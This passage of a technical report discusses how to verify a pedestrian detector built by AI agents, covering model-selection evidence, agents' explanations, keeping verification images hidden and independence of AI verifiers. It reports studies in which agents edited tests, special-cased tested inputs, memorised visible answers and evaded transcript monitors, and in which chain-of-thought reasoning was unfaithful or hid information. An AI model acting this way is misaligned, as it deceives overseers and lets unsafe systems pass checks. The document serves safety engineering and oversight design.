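Other corrections exist, and *Valuing Winners* (2026) finds that the right choice depends on the purpose. The method that best estimates the winner's performance may not give a trustworthy range. A safety case needs the lower end of a range, so the team should choose a method that estimates the lower end reliably.

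### What can replace "an expert chose this"

A good score on fresh images supports the claim that the detector meets its accuracy requirement. AMLAS also asks whether the choices behind the detector were appropriate, and the team can answer with experiments in place of an expert's opinion:

| AMLAS claim | Replacement evidence | Result that would count against the claim |
|---|---|---|
| G4.5: the type of model is appropriate | Comparison with a simpler baseline; a preference for smaller models | The baseline meets every requirement too |
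| G4.6: the parameters are appropriate | Ablations; retraining with nearby settings | Accuracy collapses after a small change |
| G4.7: the process is appropriate | A justified search space and objective; a selection rule fixed beforehand; a complete record of runs | The released model isn't the one the rule picks |

Before the search, a person should write down which designs are allowed, why the range is wide enough, and how the score combines the requirements. When an agent runs the search, it is easier to list what it may not change, such as the labels, the data split and the scoring script. Afterwards the team can sort the agent's runs by type of design and ask a specialist which types are missing. It could also run a random search with the same budget. If the agent's design is no better than the best one from the random search, the one from the random search is much easier to defend.

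A common rule for choosing among candidates is to take the smallest model whose score is within one standard error of the best. At an accuracy of 0.961 on 2,000 images, one standard error is about 0.004, so anything above roughly 0.957 qualifies. The 18-layer network scored 0.958, so the rule would pick it over the 34-layer one if it met the other requirements and was the smallest that qualified. Someone has to set the rule before the search starts, because an agent that knows the scores can find a rule to justify any of the 31 suitable candidates.

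The simpler baseline might be a standard small detector with default settings. Bertran and colleagues cite a large reanalysis by Schneider and colleagues, which found that tuning sometimes picks settings that do worse on new data than the defaults. If the baseline also meets every requirement, the team has to explain what benefit the extra complexity brings.

An ablation removes one part of the design and retrains to measure that part's contribution. Safdar and Saadeldin's agent did this unprompted after nearly every success, which is good practice, but some of the gains it reported were tiny. It credited one change with 0.12 percentage points, or 12 images in the usual CIFAR-10 test set of 10,000. The team should repeat each ablation with several seeds before drawing conclusions from gaps of that size.

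The team checks sensitivity by retraining with settings on either side of the chosen ones. If the detector averages 0.954 at the chosen learning rate, 0.952 at half that rate and 0.953 at double, the exact value hardly matters and the choice needs little defence. If it scores 0.93 at the neighbouring rates, a small change in the data could make the next version much worse. Safdar and Saadeldin found that the effects of three training settings reversed when the agent moved to a harder dataset and a larger network. Mixup, which blends pairs of training images, lowered the score by 0.68 points on the first dataset and raised it by 0.77 on the second. A team that enlarges its training set should therefore repeat the check.

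In one of AMLAS's examples, developers add a penalty for each neuron so that training favours the simplest adequate model. EASA also allows an applicant to choose a simpler model that fits slightly worse if it meets the performance requirements, because simpler models may generalise better and are easier to explain. A size limit also protects against an agent that keeps adding parts because each one raises the score a little.

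Bertran and colleagues used a further test, in which they compressed an agent's strategy into 32 tokens, roughly two dozen words, and gave it to a fresh agent along with the training data. The fresh agent matched the original at 38 of 41 points in the searches. When they deliberately let agents exploit the validation data, fresh agents did not reproduce the inflated scores. With summaries of up to 128 tokens, the test caught all 38 overfitted models and wrongly flagged 6 of 64 others. The same test could show that the detector's quality comes from choices someone can describe, instead of quirks of the test images. But Bertran and colleagues counted a result as a match if it was within 5% of the original, so 0.903 would match 0.95, and the detector's team would need a much tighter limit.

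### Whether an agent's written reasons are evidence

Agents can also explain their decisions, but these explanations may not be faithful to what actually produced the decisions, so it is risky to treat them as the expert's rationale. Most tests of faithfulness concern short answers or the chain of thought, the text a model writes while working on a problem. A development log is further removed from the decision process because the agent writes it for a reader.

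In *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Davies and Bearman (2026) describe three ways a chain of thought can fail. A model may settle on an answer and then write a justification for it. It may need the text as working space for a computation that the words don't describe, or it may hide information in its choice of words. They found that no leading AI developer reports tests covering all three. They also note that OpenAI reported a substantial decrease in how well people can monitor GPT-6 Astra's reasoning, while Anthropic's audits still find unfaithful reasoning, though less in more powerful models.

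*Project Ariadne* (2026) describes a case where an agent's justification had little effect on its answer. When the researchers forced the agent to start from the premise that humans don't cause global warming, its final answer was almost identical to the original (0.97 on a similarity scale). Similarly, Safdar and Saadeldin's agent logged a "pivot to a fundamentally different operator family" just before proposing another small variation. It wrote that entry before the experiment, so recording reasons early doesn't guarantee that they guide the next choice.

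Other evidence is more encouraging. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asked models what change to the input would alter their own answer. The rate at which these changes worked rose 12 points with each doubling of model size. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) finds that a second model can better predict a model's behaviour on similar questions after reading that model's explanation. I think an agent's stated reasons therefore contain some information about its choices, but these studies used short questions, and nobody has shown the same for a search of 400 runs.

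The detector's team can measure this for its own agent. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) defines faithfulness by a test that changes one thing in the input and, if the decision changes, checks whether the explanation mentions it. The agent said it chose 34 layers because deeper networks detect distant pedestrians better. The team could show it 50 copies of the results table, edited so that the 18-layer network has the higher overall accuracy but the figures for distant pedestrians stay the same. If the agent switches to 18 layers and doesn't mention overall accuracy, its explanation isn't faithful.

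For the safety case, though, it matters more whether the reason is true of the detector than whether it influenced the agent's choice. Suppose the internal test images contain 300 distant pedestrians. The 34-layer network finds 21 that the 18-layer one misses, and misses 12 that the other finds. If the two networks were equally good at finding distant pedestrians, a split at least that uneven would still occur about one time in six, so the data don't yet support the claim. The team can collect more images of distant pedestrians and test again. If the advantage holds up, the result supports G4.5 regardless of who proposed the reason, but an untested reason shouldn't be used as support.

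### Whether human choices were ever well justified

Engineers could fairly object that this holds agents to a standard nobody applied to people. Many networks have 34 layers because a well-known paper used that number. Galibert and colleagues, reviewing common practice for EASA, list unsuitable training objectives, badly split data, inappropriate model complexity and poorly chosen metrics among the usual mistakes.

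Yan and colleagues' records of 4,465 human development histories on Kaggle support the objection. The competitors worked in widely different ways and saved 33.5 versions each on average. If 33 versions all had a true accuracy of 0.92, the best would score about 0.933 on the detector's test images, so the winner's curse is enough to push a hand-tuned model past the requirement too.

But their comparison also found differences in how people and agents check their work. On seven competitions, agents re-ran unchanged code to confirm a result less than about a tenth as often as people did. Top human competitors returned to an abandoned approach on 9% of the occasions when they could have, and usually improved on it, while the agents almost never went back. Both agents ran on a small model, GPT-5.4 mini, so agents using stronger models may do better, and a short planning prompt made some of the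 agents' habits more like those of people.

The objection that human developers should supply the same evidence is correct. AMLAS seems to have accepted expert judgement partly because ablations and repeated training were expensive. For the detector, five ablations, six neighbouring settings and one baseline, each trained with five seeds, come to 60 runs, which adds 15% to the 400 the agent has already launched. The agent can run them itself, provided that someone else decides in advance what results would count against the design.

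## Keeping verification data hidden from the development agents

The candidate that scores best during development may have done so partly by luck. Scoring it once on new images corrects for this only if those images had no influence on development, so the agents building the pedestrian detector must learn nothing about the 1,500 verification images. A locked folder is usually enough to keep the images from human developers, but agents may also know public data sets from their own training, and they can submit hundreds of new candidates, whose scores could reveal something about the images.

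### Why a leaked image does harm

Hawkins and colleagues hide the verification data because a model that handles particular images may still fail on others like them. Suppose an agent obtained the 28 dusk images that the detector got wrong and trained the detector on them until it got all 28 right. The verification score would rise from 0.94 to 0.959 and the dusk score from 0.86 to 1.00. On the road, the detector might still get about 14% of dusk scenes wrong.

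An AMLAS team therefore runs a model on the verification data only after the developers judge the model ready for release. AMLAS is less strict about formal verification. A failed proof often produces a counterexample, an input that breaks the required property, and Hawkins and colleagues let teams use counterexamples to revise the data or the model. This exception needs a limit when agents do the development, because an agent can retrain the model to pass on a counterexample without fixing the underlying weakness.

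### Files, networks and instructions

An agent might come across the verification images in the company's storage or open a results file that lists the failures. The agents that train the detector may also learn about the images if the agent that labels them shares files or notes with them.

Telling agents not to look at verification data is weak protection. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) altered the tests in existing coding tasks to contradict the written specification. They told the agents to follow the specification and not to modify the tests, so any agent that passed must have cheated. GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks in a version built from real software repositories and 54% in another. Some agents edited the tests, and others wrote code that treated the tested cases specially.

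The wording of the prompt also strongly affected cheating. On a set of shorter problems, a stricter prompt cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 92% to 1%, but on the repository tasks GPT-5 still cheated 54% of the time with the strict prompt. Hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero for every model, but it also reduced legitimate performance somewhat. The agents developing the detector would lose less performance, because they would still have the internal test images.

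Detecting cheating afterwards is harder than removing access to the verification data. Language models that reviewed the agents' transcripts caught 86–89% of the cheating on the short problems, but only 42–65% on the repository tasks. In one case, an agent justified its code as backward compatibility and the reviewer believed it. The agents were 2025 models given deliberately impossible tasks, so the rates don't predict how often a current agent would look for the verification images. They do show that an assessor shouldn't accept an instruction in a prompt as evidence that the images stayed hidden.

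### Public data sets

Restricting agents' access to verification images does not keep the images hidden if they are already public. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a similar problem with a popular set of 500 coding problems taken from open-source projects. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three leading models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the problems. For some problems, every model could reproduce the original human-written fix or word-for-word details of the problem. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the set and recommended using privately written tests.

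Contamination also hid flaws in the problems themselves. OpenAI audited 138 problems that one of its models often failed and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, including tests that required details the task never mentioned. A model that had seen the solution could supply those details and pass, even though a correct solution without them would fail.

The parallel with the detector is imperfect, because the language model behind the agent is not the model under test. Even so, JAAD, the public pedestrian videos, is much safer as development data than as verification data. If the company verified the detector on JAAD, the agent might know from published work which clips are hard and which networks do well on them. It might also start from a downloaded network already trained on JAAD. Comparing file hashes would not reveal that earlier training, and it would also miss a resized copy of an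 image.

### What a failed attempt gives away

Even if the agent never sees the verification images, it learns something about them each time the verifiers report a failure. If they report that the detector failed at dusk, the agent can collect more dusk images, which is what the team wants. After a hundred such reports, though, the agent may have tuned the detector to the quirks of these 1,500 images. *RoboPhD*, a 2026 study of agent-run search, describes a common precaution. Two of the search methods it discusses return only an average validation score and withhold the results on individual problems. The drawback is that the agent learns little about how to improve.

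How far apart visible and hidden results can drift is clearest in programming. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, set agents 30 tasks, from a small data-format reader to an operating system kernel. The agents could see tests of each feature on its own. Hidden tests combined the same features without adding any requirement. Agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but many of their programs failed the hidden ones:

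- The gap between the two pass rates widened with the size of the program. Its 90th percentile grew by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase, although size explained only about a fifth of the variation.
- One database program passed every visible test and 35% of the hidden ones, because its features worked separately but not together.
- One search had produced a genuine compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. It then selected a program that had memorised the visible answers, which scored 97% and 0%.

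Longer searches did not reliably close the gap, and deliberate exploits like the memorised answers were rare. Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap "reward hacking", which seems too broad, since some agents probably couldn't build the harder combinations. Weaker models had larger gaps, which fits that explanation. Showing the agents richer tests cut the gap on the database task from 35 points to 9 but widened it by 25 points on the compiler. The cause matters less to an assessor than the fact that a visible score can be very weak evidence of hidden performance.

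Data science is closer to building a detector. In *GRACE-DS* (2026), after six calls to the language model, an agent with no set procedure scored 0.758 on validation data, against 0.716 for an agent with an iterative procedure. On the hidden test, it scored 0.519 against 0.641. The hidden scores are lower bounds because they count a run as zero if its final model wasn't ready after six calls, so overfitting explains only part of the reversal. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) reports that how much validation scores overstate performance in such loops depends on the size of the validation set, the number of candidates and the budget.

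The gap doesn't always appear. Sion and April (2026), in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, found that the programs their agents built were correct and that the weakness was in the agents' own tests. The programs were small services, far simpler than an operating system.

### The reusable holdout

Statisticians have looked for ways to reuse hidden data safely. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) first demonstrates the danger of reuse with 20,000 generated records, each with 10,000 random measurements and a randomly chosen label, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. The researchers split the records into a training half and a held-out half, and picked 500 measurements that seemed to predict the label in both. The resulting classifier scored over 63% on the held-out half.

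Their remedy, called Thresholdout, places a program between the developer and the held-out data. The developer submits a model, and the program compares its training score with its held-out score. If the two are close, the program returns the training score, so the developer learns almost nothing new. If they differ by more than a threshold, it adds random noise to the held-out score, returns the result and deducts one from a budget. When the budget reaches zero, the program stops returning scores. In the experiment with random labels, Thresholdout kept the developer from being misled.

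Thresholdout is a poor fit for the detector. With the experiment's threshold of 0.04, it could confirm a score of 0.961 when the held-out score was 0.925, below the requirement. The formal guarantee also needs about 40 million images, by the paper's formula, to cover 400 questions answered to within two percentage points at 95% confidence, even if the budget runs out at the first overfitted model. Dwork and colleagues don't intend the formula's settings for direct use, and their experiment worked with far less data.

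### A budget of attempts for the detector

A simpler method from the same paper works with 1,500 images. Like the one-bit feedback of Bertran and colleagues, it corrects for every sequence of replies the agent could have received.

Suppose the verifiers reply only "pass" or "fail", and the team stops at the first pass. An agent preparing its third attempt knows only that two attempts failed, whichever images caused the failures, so the images can't influence its design. The team only has to divide the 5% chance of wrongly passing a detector by the number of attempts. More detailed replies allow many more sequences of replies. If the verifiers name the worst of eight conditions after each failure, there are 8⁴ = 4,096 possible sequences before the fifth attempt, and 4,681 when those before each of the five attempts are added together.

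The table gives the score the detector needs to support an accuracy of 0.93, assuming the 1,500 images represent real use. The last column shows the chance that a detector with a true accuracy of 0.954, the average for the agent's recipe, reaches that score on one attempt.

| Attempts and replies | Histories | Correct answers needed | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 1 | 1,412 (0.941) | 99% |
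| Five attempts, "fail" only | 5 | 1,418 (0.945) | 95% |
| Five attempts, worst of eight conditions | 4,681 | 1,435 (0.957) | 34% |
| Five attempts, one failed image shown each time | About 5 trillion | 1,462 (0.975) | Under 0.1% |

These figures are worst cases because they allow for an agent that exploits every reply as fully as possible. They are still a strong reason for the verifier to reply with a single word. A good detector would nearly always pass under that rule, but if the verifier showed one failed image each time, it would have to require a score that the detector would almost never reach.

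If the only reply to a failed attempt is "fail", even 400 attempts would raise the pass mark to just 1,430 correct answers, or 0.953. A small limit on attempts is still wise because the calculation assumes that no other information leaks. An engineer might mention that the last detector "nearly made it", or an error message from a failed run might name an image. Each attempt adds another chance of such a leak.

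The count also changes after release if the company tests updated detectors on the same images. A history can then mix passes and failures, so five updates give 31 possible points to allow for, and the bar rises to 1,424. Feng, Pennello and colleagues, several of whom worked at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), studied this problem for medical software in *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (2022). Their methods pass the error allowance from an approved update on to later ones and take account of how similar successive versions are. In their experiments, this approved more of the good updates than the plain division did, while still limiting approvals of bad ones.

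### A procedure for the detector's team

1. Collect new images with the company's own cameras, after the provider finished training the language model behind the agents, and never publish them. People should label them, or a system that shares nothing with the development agents. If the provider later replaces the model, the team should check that the images still predate nothing the new model could have seen.
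2. Give the images to a custodian outside the development team, on a machine that the agents cannot reach. The team hands over frozen weights, and the custodian runs the detector without a network connection. Sion and April add that the builder's software should not be able to start, configure or stop the verifier.
3. Fix the pass mark, the scoring script and the number of attempts before the first attempt. FDA guidance from 2022 on software that marks suspicious areas in medical images likewise asks manufacturers to fix the scoring process in advance, and to use cases independent of those in development.
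4. Reply "pass" or "fail". If the agents need more help, the custodian can name a condition and accept the higher pass mark.
5. When the attempts run out, report the failure in the safety case. The old images can become development data, and the custodian collects a new set.

In Sion and April's framework, the builder receives a reproducible counterexample for each violation, but never the test code or a suggested fix, and the number of repair rounds is limited. This works well for ordinary software, but a detector has no faulty line of code to fix, so the agent's easiest response to a counterexample image is to add it to the training set. If the detector fails at dusk, the custodian could instead photograph new people at dusk and give the agents those pictures. The agents would then learn which condition failed without seeing any verification image.

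The agents also need to be allowed to give up. When Zhong and colleagues let agents stop and flag a task for a person, GPT-5's cheating on the repository tasks fell from 54% to 9%, though Claude Opus 4.1 improved much less. The agents building the detector should be able to report that they cannot reach 0.93 at dusk with the data they have, since this may be the most useful thing the safety engineers learn.

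The verification log should record who held the images, every access to them, and every submission with the exact reply. An assessor can test whether the images stayed secret by having the custodian collect a few hundred more in the same way and scoring the released detector on both sets. With 500 new images, a difference in overall score of less than about two percentage points could be due to chance, so this test could miss a small leak. Comparing scores for one condition at a time works better. If the detector scored 1.00 on the original 200 dusk images and 0.86 on 200 new ones, chance could not plausibly explain the difference.

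## Independent verification when one AI model family builds and tests

Hiding the verification images stops the development agents from fitting the detector to them, but it does not prevent the builder and the verifier from making the same mistake independently. If one language model lists the conditions to train for and, in a separate session, the conditions to test, it may leave wheelchair users off both lists. The detector would then pass without being tested on wheelchair users, and the access records would show no breach.

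### How standards secure independence

Developers tend to test what they had in mind while building, so a second party with different ideas finds different faults. NASA reports that although its best developers had worked on the Space Shuttle and the International Space Station, engineers found problems with both well into operations. NASA therefore recommends independent assessors, who bring new tools and perspectives.

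The best-known standard on the subject is IEEE 1012, and IEEE (2025) published the current edition in August of that year. It distinguishes three kinds of independence:

- **Technical:** the verifiers took no part in development and form their own understanding of the problem.
- **Managerial:** a separate organisation decides what to examine, how and when.
- **Financial:** the developers don't control the verifiers' budget.

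The US National Academies describe independence as the verifying team's freedom to work without interference or restraint. Managerial and financial independence provide that freedom, but they do little to stop the team from misreading a requirement the same way the developers did. Only technical independence addresses this problem, and a company usually shows it by naming verifiers who didn't work on the product.

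In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, Ghanem (2026) argues that this way of showing independence fails once both sides use the same AI. Two companies with separate staff, managers and budgets can license the same language model, satisfy the standard and still share blind spots. AMLAS's advice to use a separate team or organisation has the same weakness. An assessor could object that such verifiers haven't really formed their own understanding, but couldn't detect this from an organisation chart.

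Sion and April adapt the three kinds of independence to agents. Technical independence means that the verifier has no access to the builder's conversation, reasoning or tests, and may run on a different model. They replace financial independence with incentive independence, because a verifier rewarded when the product passes has the same incentive as the builder.

### The coincident-failure model

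Whether two parties make the same mistakes is a question that an engineer can put into numbers. Suppose an agent labels images and a second agent checks the labels. An error escapes if the builder makes it and the verifier misses it. For a given image *x*, let *b*(*x*) be the chance that the builder errs and *t*(*x*) the chance that the verifier misses the error. If the two err separately on that image, the chance of an escape is *b*(*x*) × *t*(*x*). Averaging over all images gives

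P(escape) = E[*b*] × E[*t*] + Cov(*b*, *t*)

where E means the average over images. The covariance, Cov, measures how far the two error rates rise and fall together from one image to the next. Engineers who simply multiply the two average rates assume that it is zero. Ghanem takes the model from Eckhardt and Lee, who pointed out in 1985 that the covariance is normally positive because some inputs are hard for everyone.

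In this invented example, 10% of the images are hard, perhaps because they show people at dusk or half hidden behind cars:

| Images | Share | Builder errs | Verifier misses an error | Errors that escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 1% | 5% | 0.05% |
| Hard | 10% | 11% | 55% | 6.05% |
| All | 100% | 2% | 10% | 0.65% |

Multiplying the averages gives a predicted escape rate of 2% × 10% = 0.2%. The true rate is 0.9 × 0.05% + 0.1 × 6.05% = 0.65%, and the difference of 0.45 percentage points is the covariance. Ghanem calls the true rate divided by the predicted rate the coincident-failure ratio, which is 3.25 here. A ratio of 1 means the two err independently, and a higher ratio means their failures tend to coincide.

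The builder would mislabel 400 of the detector's 20,000 development images. A team that assumed the builder's and checker's errors were independent would expect 40 of those wrong labels to pass the check, but 130 would. About 93% of the 130 would be on hard images, which matter most for safety.

A verifier's average miss rate can therefore be misleading. A checker that missed 30% of errors on every kind of image would leave 0.6% of labels wrong and undetected, slightly fewer than this one does, although its average miss rate is three times as high. A checker could also do better than independence predicts. If it missed 11% of errors on easy images and only 1% on hard ones, its average would still be 10%, but just 0.11% of labels would be wrong and undetected, 0.55 times the share that independence predicts.

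The ratio is specific to each pair of labeller and checker, so the same checker may have a ratio of 3 with one labeller and 1 with another. The formula also assumes that the two make errors independently on any given image. A checker that reads the labeller's explanation before deciding breaks this assumption, and more errors may escape than the formula predicts. Counting the errors that actually escape will still reveal the effect.

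### Programs that separate developers wrote

The classic test of independence concerns N-version programming, in which several teams write their own versions of the same program, and a computer runs them all and takes the majority answer. The method should be very reliable if the versions fail independently. For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two American universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students worked from one specification and could not discuss it with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before entering the experiment.

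Knight and Leveson then ran every version on a million random inputs and compared the answers with those of a well-tested reference program. Six versions never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But at least two versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 126 expected from their individual failure rates if failures were independent. Eight versions failed together on each of two inputs.

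The mistakes came from the problem more than from the students' training. Several points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the second case. Every shared fault that Knight and Leveson found in their early analysis involved students from both universities, so developers some 2,000 miles apart still made the same mistakes. The most experienced programmer of real-time systems also made mistakes that others made.

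In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI. They combined five coding agents, 23 underlying models and three programming languages into 69 configurations, gave each one the original specification, and kept the 48 programs that passed the same kind of 200-test screen. At least two programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, against 115 predicted. In 146 pairs of programs written in different languages, both programs failed at least once, and in 81 of those pairs they failed on exactly the same inputs.

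The most common error was again geometric. The specification asks whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, but many agents computed the circle that passes through all three, which can be much larger than the smallest circle that contains them. Agents from two companies could agree on this wrong answer, and a team that treated agreement as verification would have accepted it.

Ron and colleagues also found that diversity helps. When they combined the programs into every possible group of three and took the majority answer, the average number of failures per million fell from 387 to 131. However, one program accounted for more than half of all failures, and removing it alone would have cut the average to about 173.

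*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) is a broader study, covering 224 competition problems, twelve models, five languages and three prompt styles. For each pair of programs, it compared the number of shared test failures with the number expected by chance. About 66% of pairs failed together significantly more often than chance on ordinary inputs, and about 72% did on extreme ones, such as the largest allowed input.

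They also measured how much of the benefit of independence majority voting actually delivered:

| Group of three programs | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|
| All from one model | 27% |
| From different models | 44% |
| All from one style of prompt | 41% |
| From different styles of prompt | 44% |

Changing the model helped much more than changing the prompt, even though one prompt style asked for unconventional solutions. This is discouraging for a team that hopes to create an independent verifier by telling the builder's model to think like a tester. No group beat the best single model, which solved 98% of the problems it attempted in the final sample. A company with one excellent model and several mediocre ones may therefore gain little from letting them vote.

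Nogueira and colleagues also read roughly 650 faulty programs. On one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most had the same underlying flaw. They used only totals, such as the size of a grid, and ignored where things were on it. Two verifiers can therefore disagree on individual cases and still share an underlying flaw.

### Models that judge other models

These experiments compare builders with each other, but an AI verifier more often acts as a judge. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), which Tan cites on shared errors, used records of models answering multiple-choice questions. In one set, 71 models had answered 14,042 questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing among the wrong options. In a larger set of 349 models, they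 did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected from guessing.

Sharing a company raised agreement between models by only 7 percentage points in the larger set and 2 in the smaller, so choosing another provider reduced agreement only slightly. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. A verification team that relied on brand names would have counted the two models as independent.

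Kim and colleagues then used one model as a judge, marking the other models' answers against its own. The judge overestimated the accuracy of models less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. This effect was often stronger for models from the judge's provider. The judge underestimated more accurate models, because it marked their right answers wrong whenever its own were wrong.

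In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine judges mark 39 models' written answers to 8,707 questions without an answer key. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, rated Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, as 71% correct and Llama-3.1-70B as 67% correct. Yet when both models answered the same questions in multiple-choice form, Llama scored 51% and Qwen2.5-7B scored 41%. All nine judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, and the link remained after Goel and colleagues controlled for the models' accuracy.

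Both studies found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, so better models may not fix the problem. For programs, however, Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models' failures were more distinctive. The difference may come from the tasks. Weaker models share simple programming errors, such as using methods too slow for large inputs, that stronger ones avoid. The few exam questions that strong models still get wrong may mislead all models, and if the answer key is wrong, two good models will agree on the right answer and both be marked wrong. None of these studies includes the strongest models of late 2026, so a team should measure how similar its own two models' mistakes are.

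### A fresh context against another provider's model

Sion and April's experiment is closest to the choice the detector's team faces, because it compares ways of verifying one builder's code. Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote three small services and its own tests for them. Other verifiers then wrote tests as well. Sion and April counted how many of 46 seeded faults (small, deliberate errors in a correct program) each set of tests caught, averaged over five runs.

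| Who wrote the tests | Faults caught |
|---|---|
| The builder, while building | 85.1% |
| The same model, in a fresh context | 95.4% |
| GPT-5.5, from another provider, also in a fresh context | 85.1% |

The fresh verifier did better on 11 faults, worse on one and the same on 34. The builder had typically programmed a subtle rule correctly without testing it. For example, a payment service must recognise a repeated request from the same user even after a new login. The builder's tests never caught a fault that broke this rule, while the fresh verifier often did. The fresh verifier also asked about points the specification had deliberately left open, which GPT-5.5 never raised on that service.

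A verifier that shares the builder's model can still add a lot, but its fresh context may not explain all of the gain. The verifier worked in two stages, first from the specification alone and then with the code. It also saw altered programs that its tests had missed, so it could add more tests. The builder had no similar chance to improve its tests.

The result for the other provider's model is harder to interpret. GPT-5.5 may be a weaker tester for these services, regardless of its independence. It also used about 70,000 tokens per service, against 126,000 for the Claude verifier, which suggests less effort. Sion and April acknowledge that comparing one pair of models can't separate the effect of provider from that of capability. Their result shows that a verifier from a different provider isn't necessarily better, but it doesn't show whether diversity helps when two verifiers are equally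 good.

An experiment that could separate the two would let each model check both its own work and the other's. Suppose it gave these invented results:

| Verifier | Misses among model A's errors | Misses among model B's errors |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 30% | 15% |
| Model B | 25% | 40% |

Model A is the better verifier on average, but model B is the better choice for checking model A's work. Sion and April couldn't run this comparison. Their seeded faults show how often each verifier misses errors the builder didn't make, but the coincident-failure ratio also requires the verifier's miss rate on the builder's own errors, and their builder never produced a faulty program.

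The fresh verifier's tests would also have blocked a correct program in 14 of 15 runs. Six of those blocks came from a mistake in Sion and April's test-running software and disappeared once they corrected it. The tests behind the other eight mostly demanded behaviour that the specification left open. A company that treats every AI objection as a failure could waste a lot of time or start ignoring the objections.

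### From code to labels, tests and detectors

Most of these results concern programs or exam questions, so how well they apply to the pedestrian detector depends on the task.

**Labelling** resembles the exam questions in that each image has a right answer and two models can agree on a wrong one. Shared errors distort a score in the same way, but the studies' figures for those errors don't transfer to images of dark streets because the language models were answering text questions.

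Suppose the detector has a true accuracy of 0.92, so it gets 120 of the 1,500 verification images wrong, and an AI labeller has mislabelled 60 of them. If the detector learned from the same labeller, it might repeat 50 of those 60 mistakes, and the test would count all 50 as correct. The detector would then score 1,420 out of 1,500, or 0.947, and clear the pass mark of 1,412, although it really got only 1,380 right. If the labeller's mistakes were unrelated to the detector's, they would overlap on only about five images, and the score would drop to about 0.887, because unrelated label errors usually lower a good detector's score.

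Test design is closer to Sion and April's experiment, because the verifier reads a requirement and decides what could go wrong. Their results suggest that a fresh session will find conditions the builder never tested. But the detector's requirements are much vaguer than the rules for a payment service, and Ron and colleagues traced some shared failures to ambiguous parts of the specification. A second copy of the same model would probably interpret an ambiguous term such as "pedestrian" the same way as the first.

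Evaluation of the trained network is less exposed to shared blind spots than the code experiments imply. Once people have labelled the images and someone has checked the scoring script, calculating accuracy takes no judgement. The detector's errors also come from its data and training, not directly from what the language model tends to overlook. Shared blind spots enter earlier, through the agent's choice of conditions, images and labels, and again at the end if an AI judge decides whether a failure matters.

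Ghanem says that nobody had yet measured whether one model fails in the same places when it builds, defends and tests the same software. The evidence on pairs of programs and on judges suggests that it does, but this remains a hypothesis.

### What each kind of verifier restores

A team can draw on five kinds of verifier, and most projects will need several:

| Verifier | What it restores | What it leaves |
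|---|---|---|
| Same model, fresh context | Freedom from the builder's notes and earlier decisions | Whatever the model itself tends to overlook |
| Another provider's model | Some protection from errors peculiar to one model | Errors that come from shared public data or hard cases |
| Deterministic checker | Independence from the language model, for the rules it covers | Everything that nobody wrote a rule for |
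| Formal proof | Certainty about a stated property, under stated assumptions | A wrong property or a false assumption |
| Person | Knowledge from outside the model, and authority over the requirement | Fatigue, over-reliance and human mistakes |

The verifier should start in a fresh context, which takes little effort to set up, and write its tests from the requirement before it sees the code. In Sion and April's study, the verifier found most of the faults and raised nearly all the useful questions in this first stage.

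If the team uses another provider's model, it should ask what the two models have in common. Ghanem lists several possible links besides the provider, including overlapping training data, a shared ancestor whose weights or answers shaped both models, and the prompts and tools around them. If both agents load the same instructions file that describes a pedestrian as "a person walking", changing the model won't remove that shared definition.

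Deterministic checkers have narrow coverage. In *Generation and Verification* (2026), Zinovyeva, Taleb and colleagues describe a coding assistant they built for the car-parts company AUMOVIO. Engineers can run its verification tool on any code at any time. Most assistants let the agent decide when to check its work, but Zinovyeva and colleagues argue that "a check the agent can skip is not a reliable check." In a two-week trial, the nine developers used the verification tool most.

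Pattern-matching checkers found fewer rule violations in AI-written C code than in code that AUMOVIO's engineers had shipped. Zinovyeva and colleagues attribute this to what the checkers measure, not to better code. The checkers searched the text of the code for patterns, so they could not judge rules about meaning or about how data moves through a program. The prompts also contained the rules being checked. For the detector, a script can prove that no training file appears in the test set, but it can't show whether the test set is any good. The script isn't an independent check if the builder wrote it, so someone else has to write or review it.

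A formal proof covers every case its property describes, and the program that checks the proof doesn't share the language model's systematic errors. But nobody can yet prove much about a large neural network, so proof is better suited to the ordinary code around it, such as the code that resizes images and converts bounding-box coordinates.

People also make correlated mistakes, as Knight and Leveson's students did. Ghanem argues that a person only needs to err differently from the AI builder, which is plausible because the two learned in very different ways. But that difference is easily lost when people work with an AI. In a study that Ghanem cites, programmers with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than those without and were more likely to believe it was secure. Besides having reviewers judge before they see the AI's answer, the team should occasionally plant known errors to check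 that reviewers still catch them.

People can label the detector's 1,500 verification images in about four hours and a script can do the scoring, so AI verifiers are most useful for proposing untested conditions. A person still has to approve the requirement.

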